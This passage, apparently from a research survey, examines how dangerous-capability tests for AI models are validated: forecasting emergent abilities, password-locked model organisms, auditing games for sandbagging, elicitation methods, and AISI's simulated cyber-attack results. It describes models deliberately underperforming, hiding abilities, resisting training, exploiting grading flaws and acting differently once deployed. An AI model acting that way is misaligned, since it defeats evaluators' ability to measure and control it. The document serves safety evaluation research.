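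Training the small models with more random seeds would improve a forecast of the average score, but a developer releases one particular model. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) reports that small models of the same size trained to add numbers often fell into two groups, one that did well on longer numbers than it had seen in training and one that did badly. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) studied language models of up to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds at each size, and found that abilities also appear abruptly and at random points during training. If a dangerous ability behaves like this, a forecast score of 30% might be correct on average but wrong for every model, since some would score near zero and others very high. Nobody has shown that the pattern holds for the largest models.

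Some models are too weak to be useful for this prediction. Under truncation, Delphi models below 10^22 FLOPs scored at most 12% even when shown the whole solution. Logit mixing avoided this problem on GSM8K, but it requires access to both models' scores for each token and, in the version the researchers used, a teacher that divides text into the same tokens. The teacher may not need the ability itself, since a correct solution in its prompt could make it strong enough, but for the most dangerous tasks nobody should write that solution.

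Evaluators outside the large companies also seldom have a series of models that differ only in scale. Of the five families in the study, only Delphi was built to be such a series. Successive commercial models also differ in their data, their training methods and how long they reason before answering. A forecast along a single scale C treats all these differences as extra compute.

Even an accurate forecast would not validate a detector. The experiments show that help and scale can have similar effects on the proportion of correct answers, but not that a weak model with hints writes the same kind of answer as a strong model without them. Any difference matters little if a program checks a final number, but more if human experts judge a plan, as they do in Anthropic's tests of whether models can help with weapons. A model that has received half the reference solution will probably produce something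 close to it. Experts who recognise that as good work may still miss the same ability in a later model that uses an unfamiliar method.

### Forecasting by fine-tuning and repeated sampling

Further training on a task can take the place of hints. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, found that fine-tuned models begin to succeed at a smaller scale than models that see only a few examples in the prompt. The more training examples they get, the earlier this happens. The researchers fine-tuned small models with varying amounts of data and fitted a formula for the point at which success begins:

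E(D) = k × log(D)^α + C

Here D is the number of training examples, and k, α and C are fitted constants. E is measured in loss, a model's average error in predicting text, which falls as models improve. To forecast when models will succeed without fine-tuning, they set D to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt.

On four standard tests, the formula correctly located the point at which larger models rose above chance, but only when it was fitted to models fairly close to that point. Depending on the test, the first successful models had used 1.9 to 4.3 times as much compute as the most advanced models used to fit the formula. That is much less than the thousandfold gap in the best result from hinting, but hinting forecasts a score, while the formula forecasts where success begins. Snell and colleagues also predicted that success on a hard programming test, on which all three Llama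 2 models scored almost zero, would begin at about 325 billion parameters, with a range from 250 to 500 billion. They had no larger model from the same series to check this prediction.

Fine-tuning is also a form of elicitation, so a run may reveal that a current model already has the ability. But it needs training data for the task, and even the smallest useful sets often contain a few hundred examples. For a dangerous task, such a set is more hazardous than a single reference solution. Snell and colleagues also caution that fine-tuning may work less well for agents, which must combine many skills.

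Repeated sampling leaves the task unchanged, so it doesn't assume that a weak model's results with hints predict a stronger model's results without them. *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) presents PassUntil, a method in which a model attempts a problem until it has succeeded once or twice, up to 100,000 attempts. Many success rates that had appeared to be zero turned out to be small but positive, and the researchers could extend them to larger models with the formula p = exp(−cN^(−α)), where p is the success rate, N is the number of parameters, and c and α are fitted constants.

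Researchers used models of up to 1.5 billion parameters to predict that a model with 2.4 billion would succeed on 5.987% of attempts at a programming test. The measured rate was 5.990%. The prediction was very close, but the target model was only 1.6 times the size of the largest model used to make the prediction. On a task of guessing film titles from emojis, the same approach predicted 0.31%, and the true rate was 0.26%. The formula also failed to fit five of eight tasks that required models to follow unusual patterns, because success rates rose faster and faster as models grew. On the other three, at least one of the smallest models never succeeded in 100,000 attempts.

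Measuring how much guidance a model needs can put a lower limit on success rates too small to measure by sampling. Wen, Ma and Liang (2026), in *Priced Guidance*, prove that a model which needs K bits of guidance on average can succeed unaided with probability at least 2^(−K). This limit applies to the same model, not to a stronger one, and it can be too low to be useful. The best single model in their experiments needed a median of about 70 bits to arrive at the central idea of a recent research paper, so its guaranteed success rate is only about 1 in 10^21.

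For dangerous capabilities, repeated sampling is practical only where each attempt takes little time and money and a program can check whether it succeeded. Finding a flaw in a piece of software may meet these conditions, but a weapons scenario that occupies a team for 16 hours and then needs expert graders does not.

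## Checking a test on models and people known to have an ability

Graded hints and scaling forecasts can suggest when a model might acquire an ability, but neither shows that a test would detect the ability in a model that has it. The direct way to check is to run the test on a positive control, a subject that evaluators already know has the ability. If the test misses the ability in the control, its negative results for other subjects are not evidence that they lack it.

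*Doc2Harness* (2026), a benchmark in which language models build the software around a coding agent, includes positive controls. One of its tests checks that the agent can't use a symbolic link (a shortcut to another file) to read a file outside its workspace. The agent would also fail to read the file if the link were broken, so the benchmark opens the link with a different tool to confirm that the file is readable. If it isn't, every test that relies on the link counts as failed, whatever its own result. Another control checks that links within the workspace still work, because software that refused every link would also pass the first test.

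These controls are simple because anyone can create a readable file. A test for an ability that no model has can't be checked this way, because developers don't know how to train a model that could, for example, replace a world-leading weapons specialist. If they succeeded, they would have created the danger that the test was meant to detect.

Researchers can instead take a lesser ability that models already have, such as programming, and hide it so that ordinary testing misses it. This produces a *model organism*, which is a model trained or prompted to have a known property so that researchers can try a method on it. If evaluators fail to recover the hidden ability, their elicitation is too weak, and if a correct answer earns no credit, their grading is faulty. The model organism can't show whether the task measures the dangerous ability, because it doesn't have that ability either.

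### Password-locked models

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) introduced the most widely used organisms of this kind in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*. A password-locked model performs well only if the prompt contains a password. The researchers made them as follows:

1. They chose a capable model and a much weaker one. For programming, these were a Deepseek model with 7 billion parameters and a Pythia model with 1 billion.
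2. They trained the weak model to make a real attempt at the task, since it otherwise often produced nothing relevant.
3. They collected strong and weak answers to problems of the same kind.
4. They fine-tuned the capable model on both, pairing the strong answers with prompts that contained the password and the weak answers with prompts that did not.

They then tried to recover the ability without the password. Because they knew the score with the password, they could work out how much of the hidden ability each method recovered:

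share recovered = (score after elicitation − locked score) / (score with password − locked score)

Suppose a model scores 10% when locked, 50% with the password and 46% after elicitation. Elicitation has recovered 36 of the 40 hidden points, or 90%. That is enough to catch this model if the detector's threshold is 40%, but not if it is 48%.

For tasks with long answers, such as programming and mathematics, training on a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred demonstrations, possibly because each answer carries so little information. Training on demonstrations from one subject usually unlocked other locked subjects too, even when each had its own password.

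The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. When a weaker model, Llama 7B, produced them, the locked model ended up better than Llama but often far below its own full ability, no matter how many demonstrations it received. Greenblatt and colleagues note that this weakens the conclusions from Anthropic's tests of Claude 3, which used demonstrations from an earlier Claude to try to draw out Claude 3's weapons-related and hacking abilities.

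If evaluators can't produce good answers but can recognise them, they can use reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat outputs that earn a reward. In one version, the locked model wrote 640 solutions per round, and the researchers trained it on the best 64. After 50 rounds, the training had recovered most of the hidden programming ability, provided that the weak answers the model had learned to imitate were good enough.

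When the weak answers were very poor, reinforcement learning was slow or failed, because the model produced too few good solutions to reinforce. A model that is right once in 10,000 attempts would produce about three correct solutions over all 50 rounds, among the 3,200 used for training. This matters for dangerous capabilities because evaluators would turn to reinforcement learning if a model's ability exceeded that of any human who could demonstrate the task.

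Greenblatt and colleagues count a model as having a hidden ability only if a "reasonable" prompt would reveal it, meaning one that doesn't supply the ability itself. For example, the prompt may ask the model to translate like a professional but may not include a French–English dictionary. By this standard, a model that succeeds only after a hint containing the key idea hasn't shown a hidden ability.

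Password-locked models may also be easier to unlock than models that hide an ability for some other reason, perhaps because they practised the strong behaviour during training. In an experiment with very small models, those locked from the start of training needed two to four times as many demonstrations to unlock as those locked afterwards, though the number was still small.

### Which methods recover a hidden ability

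*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter et al., 2025) compared a wider range of methods, using password-locked models and "circuit-broken" ones, which have a tougher lock. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026) reports that prompting and fine-tuning could recover hidden abilities in that study, but activation steering, which alters a model's internal state as it runs, could not. Only fine-tuning worked for programming, the hardest case, so *The Elicitation Game* recommended fine-tuning.

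Le and colleagues have since overturned the verdict on steering for multiple-choice questions. Earlier attempts added a fixed amount to the model's internal state in a chosen direction. Their method, reference-grafting, replaces the model's value in that direction with the value it has when the model answers honestly:

h → h − (h·v)v + t*v

Here h is the list of numbers that makes up the internal state at one layer, v is a direction of length 1 that separates honest answers from deliberately poor ones, and t* is the value along v for honest answers. Subtracting (h·v)v removes the current value along v, and adding t* times v sets it to t*.

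In one small model, the value was −28 when the model was locked and 68 when it was unlocked. Accuracy stayed low until the researchers had moved the value about 61% of the way from locked to unlocked, to roughly 31, and then rose steeply. Moving the value only to zero therefore leaves the model locked, which helps explain why weaker forms of steering had failed.

Reference-grafting recovered 94% to 101% of the hidden performance in eleven password-locked models, about as much as fine-tuning. On models released with *The Elicitation Game*, it recovered 99% and 94% for two versions of Mistral 7B but only 44% for Gemma-2-9B. It also unlocked programming ability in three coding models, though Le and colleagues had built these themselves and did not test a harder lock. Reference-grafting failed on circuit-broken models.

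The method succeeded on all eleven models, but it could still fail on up to 24% of similar models, which is the 95% upper bound given by the formula for a run of failures. This bound assumes that the eleven are a fair sample of the models evaluators will meet, but the Gemma result shows that a change of model can matter.

Evaluators would also need examples of the model answering honestly. Two to five pairs of honest and poor responses were enough to find the direction, and it carried over between subjects, so that one found with school science questions also recovered hidden hazardous knowledge. But it didn't carry over between models that hid their abilities in different ways. Researchers can get honest responses from a model organism by using the password, but they may have none to use as examples for a model whose ability nobody has ever seen.

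The same difficulty applies to the method in *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues, 2026), which requires observing a model both when it is told to answer well and when it is told to do badly. The researchers gave four models the same questions in both conditions and found the attention heads (components that combine information from different parts of a text) whose activity became least coordinated with that of related heads. Switching these off recovered more of the hidden performance than switching off randomly chosen heads did on average, and lowered honest accuracy by at most 1.25 percentage points.

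### Five models and a team of testers

Recovering a known ability is easier than judging whether an unfamiliar model is hiding one. Deliberate underperformance on a test is called *sandbagging*. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), from AISI, the research organisation FAR.AI and Anthropic, ran an experiment to see whether testers could recognise it.

One team prepared five models, including two "sandbaggers" that underperformed on at least one task unless they received a password. Each sandbagger had to score at least 10 percentage points higher with its password, by a statistically significant margin. The other three had to score within 5 points of the models they were made from. A second team of three or four people, who didn't know which models were which, spent 160 person-hours studying the models' answers, trying different prompts and examining their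 internal activity. They then had another 80 person-hours when they could also train the models.

The testers gave these overall probabilities that each model was sandbagging:

| Model | What it did | Before training was allowed | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Underperformed on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Underperformed on hacking exercises | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Honest | 92% | 92% |
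| Maple | Honest | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Honest | 95% | 95% |

The testers classified one model correctly in the first phase and two in the second. After the first phase they recommended deploying only Cedar, the sandbagger they had missed. Their probabilities may be exaggerated, because to win they had to give every sandbagger at least a 90% probability of sandbagging and every honest model at most 50%.

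Five models are too few to measure the testers' skill. Someone tossing a coin for each model would get at most one right 19% of the time and at most two right half the time. The testers had done much better in an earlier trial game with easier models, where they caught one of two sandbaggers, were moderately suspicious of the other and raised no false alarms. The result therefore depends heavily on how hard the models are to classify, and nobody knows which set better resembles a model that sandbags of its own accord.

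Training restored performance far more successfully than it identified sandbaggers. The testers repeatedly trained Cedar on one transcript of a stronger model solving a problem from the evaluation, which brought Cedar to at least its full performance. The testers ran out of time to try this on Oak's hacking exercises, but when the researchers did so after the game, Oak's score rose by 35 percentage points.

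Oak's password raised its score by only 13 points, so the training did more than recover the ability Oak had been hiding. The training also raised the scores of some honest models. Baobab gained 10 points on graduate-level science questions, so the testers remained suspicious of it. In tic-tac-toe, most models' scores rose to nearly 100%, because the opponent always played the same way and a model could win by repeating the demonstrated moves. A higher score after training may therefore reflect a hidden ability, a new one or a memorised answer.

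Evaluators who only want to know how dangerous a model could be don't have to determine whether it was sandbagging. They can use the score after training, as Taylor and colleagues recommend for now, and accept some false alarms. If users will be able to fine-tune the model, any ability it can learn from one demonstration is part of the risk anyway. Memorisation can still inflate the score, but evaluators can limit this by testing on problems that the demonstration doesn't answer.

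Anti-refusal training, which teaches a model to comply with requests it would normally decline, takes fewer resources and had revealed hidden abilities in earlier work. But it didn't raise the performance of either sandbagging model in the game. Training on demonstrations of other tasks helped with Cedar but hardly at all with Oak.

### Elicitation without expert demonstrations

For a dangerous ability that no person or model has demonstrated, evaluators will have no correct transcripts. *Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision*, a 2026 study, examined whether supervisors weaker than a model can get its best work from it. The researchers trained a capable model to sandbag on competition mathematics, graduate-level science and competitive programming, then used only weaker models to supervise its retraining.

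When the supervisor was moderately weaker than the model, fine-tuning on its demonstrations restored nearly all of the model's performance. When the supervisor was much weaker, fine-tuning alone restored less, but adding reinforcement learning afterwards made up the difference. The weak demonstrations stopped the sandbagging, and reinforcement learning could then raise performance above the level of the demonstrations. Reinforcement learning by itself almost always led the model to exploit flaws in the grading instead of doing better work.

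These results are more encouraging than those Greenblatt and colleagues got from Llama's demonstrations alone, and they suggest using the two kinds of training in sequence. But the method worked only if the model could not tell training from deployment. A model that could tell them apart might perform well during training and go back to sandbagging afterwards. The researchers also confirmed that performance had returned by checking final answers, which nobody could do for a weapons design that no expert can assess.

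A model's failure to improve under reinforcement learning is weak evidence that it lacks an ability. In *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026), some models trained to resist reinforcement learning did so on biosecurity and AI research tasks, but fine-tuning on good examples quickly restored their performance.

### People as positive controls

For some tasks, people can serve as positive controls. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, used people this way on a large scale in *RE-Bench*, a test of whether AI agents can do the work of AI researchers. Wijk, Lin and colleagues built seven research engineering tasks, such as making code run faster. They gave people and AI agents the same starting solution, computing hardware and way to score their progress.

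Sixty-one experts made 71 eight-hour attempts. They scored above zero in 82% of them and matched or beat the reference solutions in 24%. The high share of nonzero scores shows that the tasks were possible in the time allowed and that the grader could register success, so an impossible task or a broken grader is unlikely to explain an AI agent's score of zero. Because far fewer attempts matched or beat the reference solutions, the tasks were also hard enough to distinguish a good attempt from an excellent one.

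Evaluators need such figures for each task separately. With an average of 82%, about 13 attempts scored nothing. Each task had roughly ten attempts, so a single task that everyone failed could account for most of those 13.

Human success doesn't show that an AI would succeed in the same way. The agents in the study used models from 2024 that are now long out of date. They submitted new solutions more than ten times as fast as the experts, but most of those solutions scored close to zero. On one task, two of the models found better solutions than all nine human experts.

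The comparison also changed with the time allowed. The best agents scored four times as high as the experts when each had two hours per task. The experts were narrowly ahead at eight hours, and scored twice as high as the agents when both had 32 hours spread over several attempts. A test that flags a model when it "matches an expert" could therefore give different results for the same model, depending on the time limit.

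For an ability like CB-2, few people could serve as controls, and evaluators can't ask them to carry out the target task. Evaluators can ask specialists to do a harmless proxy task, as in Anthropic's RNA design challenge, but this validates only the proxy. If a model develops an ability that no human has, there will be no human controls.

### Judging a model organism

A badly made model organism can mislead the people who test methods on it. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, propose three criteria for a good one. It should reliably show the intended behaviour, and only under the intended conditions. It should keep the general abilities of the model it came from. Its outputs and internal activity should look natural, without obvious traces of the special training.

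Wang and colleagues reviewed eleven earlier projects that built model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to show a particular behaviour. All eleven had measured the intended behaviour, but none had fully reported whether the organisms could still hold an ordinary conversation. When Wang and colleagues re-examined 80 organisms from one of these projects, conversational quality had fallen to 86% of the original model's level. On their scale for how natural the written reasoning looked, the organisms scored 47% of the original. A different training method restored much of the loss on both measures.

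This damage affected conclusions about the methods being tested. Among 19 organisms from another project, a common technique for reading a model's internal state worked better on those that had kept more of their general knowledge (rank correlation 0.76). A researcher with only the damaged organisms might have rejected a useful technique. Wang and colleagues studied methods for interpreting models, not for eliciting abilities, but damaged organisms would cause a similar problem for elicitation because researchers could mistake lost ability for hidden ability.

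Jang and colleagues address that problem in their criteria for organisms that resist training. Researchers should be able to confirm that the organism still has the ability, and the same training should work on an ordinary model. Otherwise, a failure to recover the ability might only mean that the organism had lost it or that the training was broken.

### When elicitation bounds risk

A test directly shows the least a model can do, but a developer needs an upper limit on the model's abilities to declare it safe. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues that safeguards must therefore allow for the model being more capable than a test has shown, by an unknown margin. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) states that tests cannot yet rule out a given harmful capability.

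*When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, separates the risk that people will draw out a model's dangerous ability from the risk that the model will reveal one by itself once it is deployed.

In the first case, the evaluators stand in for the attackers, so the limit holds if the evaluators are at least as capable. A hundred full-time contractors are probably more skilled than the lone terrorists who might misuse a model, but they can't match the entire machine-learning community, which will keep finding better methods after the test. A developer can repeat the test as methods improve, but if the result is worse, it can withdraw the model only if it has kept the weights on its own secure servers instead of publishing them.

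For a model that might be sandbagging, the developer can try to show that sandbagging is unlikely, for instance because the model can't work out how to do it. Otherwise, the developer has to train it away, and the argument then has three premises:

1. If the model sandbags on the test, it also sandbags on the training tasks.
2. Sandbagging on those tasks earns a worse training score.
3. Training removes behaviour that earns a worse score.

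The first premise can fail when there are few tasks. Suppose a developer has ten dangerous tasks, trains on five and tests on the other five. If a model sandbags on only one task, because that ability matters most to its goals, that task may be in the test half, so the model is never trained on it. Oak, which underperformed on a single kind of task, is a small example.

The second premise fails if people can't recognise or demonstrate the model's best work. This may happen well before models surpass people in general, because a model's best strategy can differ from a human's. Redwood notes that AI agents on RE-Bench checked their scores about eight times as often as the human experts. Training a model to imitate an expert could therefore make it worse at a task it can already do. Similarly, the reference method lowered Claude Sonnet 4's scores in *InnovatorBench*.

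Experiments with model organisms mainly test the third premise. Redwood finds it plausible that training removes sandbagging quickly, since "do not sandbag" is a simple rule to learn. It thinks that confirming this in a few varied organisms would be fairly strong evidence. Results from password-locked models mostly confirm it when good demonstrations are available. But researchers designed all of these organisms to underperform, and a model that developed this behavior on its own might respond differently.

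Even if elicitation worked on every model organism, researchers could check that it restores an ability only up to a level they have already observed. Redwood gives the example of a model that learns from experience as it works. Its developer might train it on tasks that last for days, and it might then be able to learn over a month. If the developer could not train it for the longer period and the model hid this ability, nobody would have a score to compare with the elicitation result.

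## Comparing a test's warnings with what later models could do

A model organism lets researchers check a test against an ability that they hid themselves. If no model has the ability yet, researchers can't check the test directly until one acquires it. Evaluators can finalize a test now, run it unchanged on every new model, and later see whether it gave a warning before the ability appeared, how early the warning came, and how often it gave false alarms. How well a test predicts later outcomes is called its *predictive validity*. Psychologists measure it for aptitude tests by comparing applicants' scores with their later job performance.

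Evaluators can use a detector to judge the model under test or to warn about later models. If it fires on a model that lacks the ability, six months before another model acquires it, the result is a false alarm about the first model but a successful warning about later ones. Evaluators therefore need to record beforehand which use they intend, the threshold, the amount of elicitation, and what will count as the ability having appeared. If they wait until they know the outcome, they can nearly always find a threshold at which the detector would have fired at a convenient time.

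Each ability also gives only one observation of whether the warning came in time. If a detection method works on the first ability tested, the 95% lower bound on its success rate across abilities is 5%, even if abilities behave like independent draws from one population. Ten successes out of ten would raise the bound to 74%. Abilities also differ in how long it takes to confirm success. A program can check within seconds whether a model has broken into a computer, but confirming that a new biological design works may take months in a laboratory, so a method that suits the first may fail on the second.

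### Partial progress on a simulated attack

Hacking is the best-documented case, because AISI has tested it since 2023, when models could do very little. AISI's hardest short exercises typically require more than ten years of human experience. According to its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, no model could complete one before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73% of the time.

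The later successes show that most of these exercises were solvable and that the grader could register a solution, but not that every earlier score of zero was correct. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that models solved about 8% of the tasks in its wider suite of short exercises only when they had at least 10 million tokens, so a low token limit could have produced some of the zeros.

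AISI also built a longer test, The Last Ones, which simulates an attack on a company network of about 20 machines. It has 32 steps, from reconnaissance to control of the network, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. The results below come from *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, the evaluation of Mythos Preview, and a joint assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3 by AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI (2026).

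| Model | Date | Token limit | Average steps out of 32 | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | 10 million | 1.7 | None |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 10 million | 9.8 | None |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 100 million | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 100 million | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 100 million | 17 | 1 of 10 |

Counting steps showed steady progress while counting complete attacks would have given only zeros. But the step count was a poor guide to when a model would complete the attack. A straight line through the two averages at 10 million tokens rises by 0.45 steps a month and reaches step 32 in early 2030. Assuming constant percentage growth moves that date to early 2027. Mythos Preview completed the attack two months after Opus 4.6 came out.

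Much of that error comes from the token budget. No model AISI tested could finish the attack with less than 30 million tokens, so a test capped at 10 million could not have recorded a complete attack by any of them, including Mythos Preview. A budget of up to 100 million tokens gave a better warning. With it, Opus 4.6 got halfway on average, and the best single run before Mythos Preview reached step 22. That step count overstates the model's progress, because the later steps take longer. The first 22 steps are 69% of the total but made up only about 6 of the 14 hours that AISI then estimated a human expert would need.

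This would have been a usable warning only with the right threshold, and nobody had published one. A rule that triggered at an average of 16 steps would have flagged Opus 4.6 about two months before the first complete attack, while a threshold of 17 would have given no advance notice. Either threshold would have looked reasonable beforehand, but anyone choosing between them now already knows which one works.

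It is hard to tell whether the 16-step rule correctly judges the model being tested. Opus 4.6 triggered its warning and then failed all ten attempts, while Kimi K3 got only one step further on average and succeeded once. A model that succeeds on 10% of attempts fails ten in a row 35% of the time, so these results can't show that the warning was a false alarm or that Opus 4.6 was less able to finish than Kimi K3.

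A model can also stall partway through for several reasons. GLM-5.2, a model whose weights anyone can download, kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then got stuck. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* points out that such a result doesn't show whether a model lacks the hacking skill for a particular step or the ability to keep a long operation going. The distinction matters for forecasting because the two abilities could improve at very different rates.

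AISI's second simulation, Cooling Tower, gave less warning. It is a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, and in February 2026 the most recent models averaged 1.2 to 1.4 steps. Mythos Preview also failed to complete it at first, but it got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part, so the failure was weak evidence about its skill with industrial equipment. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of the same model completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts, which evaluators would have missed if they had tested only the first version.

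AISI later built harder simulations, and its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes the hardest so far, which has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run they completed. AISI had expected the test to hold "for a lot longer", as Shanklin (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. At most eight months passed between the first complete attack on The Last Ones and the first on this much harder network, which is one measurement of how much warning an easier test gives before models pass a harder one.

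This record mostly shows whether progress on one simulation predicts success on the same simulation or a harder one. It does not establish how well the tests predict real attacks. The Last Ones has no defenders, and setting off a security alert carries no penalty. Zero Energy is more realistic, but Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that it also had no security team watching, and that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start.

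### Estimates of the pace

AISI also measures progress by *time horizon*, the length of task a model can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task would take a human expert. In December 2025, AISI reported that the time horizon for hacking was doubling roughly every eight months, and called this an upper bound on the doubling time. By February 2026, its internal estimate of the doubling time since late 2024 was 4.7 months. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends.

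The revision makes a large difference to anyone planning ahead. Over a year, an eight-month doubling time multiplies the horizon by 2.8 and a 4.7-month one by 5.9. AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could do 16-minute tasks with 80% reliability. From there, eight-hour tasks would be 39 months away at the slower rate and 23 months away at the faster one. Mythos Preview appeared about six months after Sonnet 4.5 and solved all six of the suite's tasks longer than eight hours on every attempt. (The comparison exaggerates the surprise somewhat, since Sonnet 4.5 was not the leading model for hacking.)

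AISI had checked its 4.7-month estimate by leaving out one model at a time, and the result stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. That range covers uncertainty about the past trend but not the chance that the trend will change. Mythos Preview did so well on the longest tasks that nobody could measure how far above the trend it was.

The estimated pace also depends on the test's settings. AISI capped these runs at 2.5 million tokens to compare models over time. When it raised the cap to 50 million, the trend over the past year became about 60% steeper, because newer models make better use of a large token budget. The higher cap also raised the leading models' horizon from about 2 hours to about 14, so the lower cap had hidden part of their current ability as well as part of the acceleration.

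Other researchers had already estimated shorter doubling times. In *extending cyber task horizons*, Peters (2025) describes a June 2025 estimate of roughly five months, based on five sets of hacking tasks. The firm Lyptus Research later put the doubling time at 9.8 months since 2019 but 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. A government in 2025 would have had little basis for preferring Peters's five months to AISI's eight. A record of past forecasts might have helped, but AISI says that its trend lines are not predictions. That is a fair description of a fitted curve, but it means there is no forecast to check against later results.

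Tests of how much AI helps people have also become outdated quickly. An earlier study by the research organisation RAND found no statistically significant benefit from AI for people attempting hacking challenges, and participants almost never solved the harder ones. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, gave the same challenges to an agent running Claude Sonnet and Opus 4.6, which solved each in under an hour with little guidance. The models were newer, but the test had also changed, from people using an AI assistant to an agent working almost alone. A test that measures only how much AI helps people can miss what a model can do with little human help.

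### Steady progress behind a row of failures

An ability can seem to appear suddenly because of how evaluators grade it. Suppose a task has 14 requirements, and a model meets each one independently with the same probability. At 50% per requirement, the model gets everything right about once in 16,000 attempts. At 80% it succeeds 4% of the time, at 90% about 23%, and at 95% nearly half the time. An evaluator who records only complete successes would see little change as the rate per requirement rises from 50% to 80%, then a sharp increase as it rises from 80% to 95%.

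An experiment published in 2026 shows the same pattern in real models. Twelve models released over three years each made three attempts to reproduce a 2018 piece of AI research. In the original, two players take turns revealing pixels of a handwritten digit to a judge, which sees only six pixels. One player argues for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one. The model's program has to train the judge and play the game properly, and a correct version must meet 14 listed requirements.

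When each attempt was judged as a whole, almost all failed until GPT-5, but the number of requirements met had been rising since GPT-3.5. GPT-4o either left the hard parts as placeholders or got the game's search procedure wrong. o1 built a genuine version of the search and the game in one of its three attempts. GPT-4.1 and o3 came close but made subtle mistakes, such as a missing minus sign that made the two players cooperate. By GPT-5.6, all three attempts substantially reproduced the research.

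Anyone who had the list could therefore have measured progress years before the first success. Milestones offer the same advantage, but these requirements need not be met in order. However, the list dates from 2026, when it was already clear which models would succeed. An evaluator in 2023 could have seen the count rise without knowing whether the last few requirements would take one year or ten. The count also treats a missing minus sign like any other unmet requirement, although that one error ruins the experiment. The original research had been public since 2018, so later models may have done better partly because they had seen more material about it in training.

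Like graded hints, a full list of requirements depends on a known solution. Here the solution was in the published paper, but evaluators have no known solution for a novel weapon.

### A forecast fixed before the test

*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) comes much closer to the ideal of recording a prediction and waiting for the result. It studies a simple ability called induction. If a text has mentioned "Ada Lovelace" and the word "Ada" appears again, a model with this ability predicts "Lovelace". Small language models tend to acquire induction abruptly during training. Shortly before, they develop a component called a previous-token head, which lets the model link each word to the one before it.

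Howe first trained 30 small models that differed only in their random seed. Induction appeared between training steps 5,650 and 7,400, and the precursor crossed a fixed threshold a median of 975 steps earlier. Howe also tried a rule based on the model's overall prediction error. It was just as good at predicting the order in which the runs would acquire induction (rank correlation 0.977 for both), but its median lead was only 50 steps, so it was mostly detecting the change as it happened. Howe recommends always reporting the lead time with the correlation, because the correlation alone doesn't show this difference.

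Howe then froze the rule that induction should appear between 825 and 1,125 steps after the precursor's score reaches 0.10. In a blind test on ten new runs, with a wider model and less repetition in the training text, induction appeared within that interval in all ten. In a second blind test, with a different artificial language, it did so in nine runs out of ten.

To measure false alarms, Howe built training runs in which induction could not appear. Some used text with all repetition removed, so the model had nothing to learn induction from. Others used a single-layer model, which cannot support it. The rule gave no false alarms on 18 such runs, 15 from the original set and 3 from the first blind test. This gives a 95% upper bound of 15% on the false-alarm rate for similar runs. The ten correct intervals give a 95% lower bound of 74% on how often the interval is right.

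Most of these blocked runs were easy cases. Without repetition, the precursor didn't help the models either, so it never formed and couldn't trigger a warning. Howe therefore designed a "trap" language in which knowing the previous word helps with ordinary prediction. There, the precursor formed even where induction couldn't, and the simple rule gave a false alarm on all ten blocked runs. A combined rule, which also required the first signs of copying in the model's output, gave no false alarms and had a median lead of 1,900 steps.

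Evaluators of dangerous abilities could make the same mistake. A skill that seems to precede a dangerous ability may be useful for many other things, in which case it will also appear in models that never develop that ability. Ten or twenty harmless models that lack the skill can't reveal this problem. Evaluators need models that have the skill but lack the dangerous ability.

The timing rule also failed under changes that the first two blind tests did not include. Halving either the learning rate or the number of examples per training step more than doubled the gap between precursor and ability. Howe replaced the fixed interval with a proportional rule, which predicts that induction will appear at about 1.19 times the step at which the alarm goes off. The new rule passed a blind test on five fresh runs. A developer who changes its training recipe between models would have to expect similar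 failures.

Howe's models were very small, with two layers, and were trained on artificial languages and ran on a single consumer graphics card. Researchers had already identified a precursor to induction, which is not true of most dangerous abilities. The precursor also appeared before induction in larger public models, of up to about a billion parameters, but there are too few comparable runs of those models to test the timing.

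Developers also train their largest model only once, so they have no set of similar runs to calibrate on. Howe suggests they could still build blocked models by removing the data an ability needs. AISI has seen early evidence that removing certain harmful data can prevent a model from learning a harmful ability, but it is unclear how reliably. Blocked models would help measure false alarms, but not sensitivity.

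### Methods calibrated on weaker models

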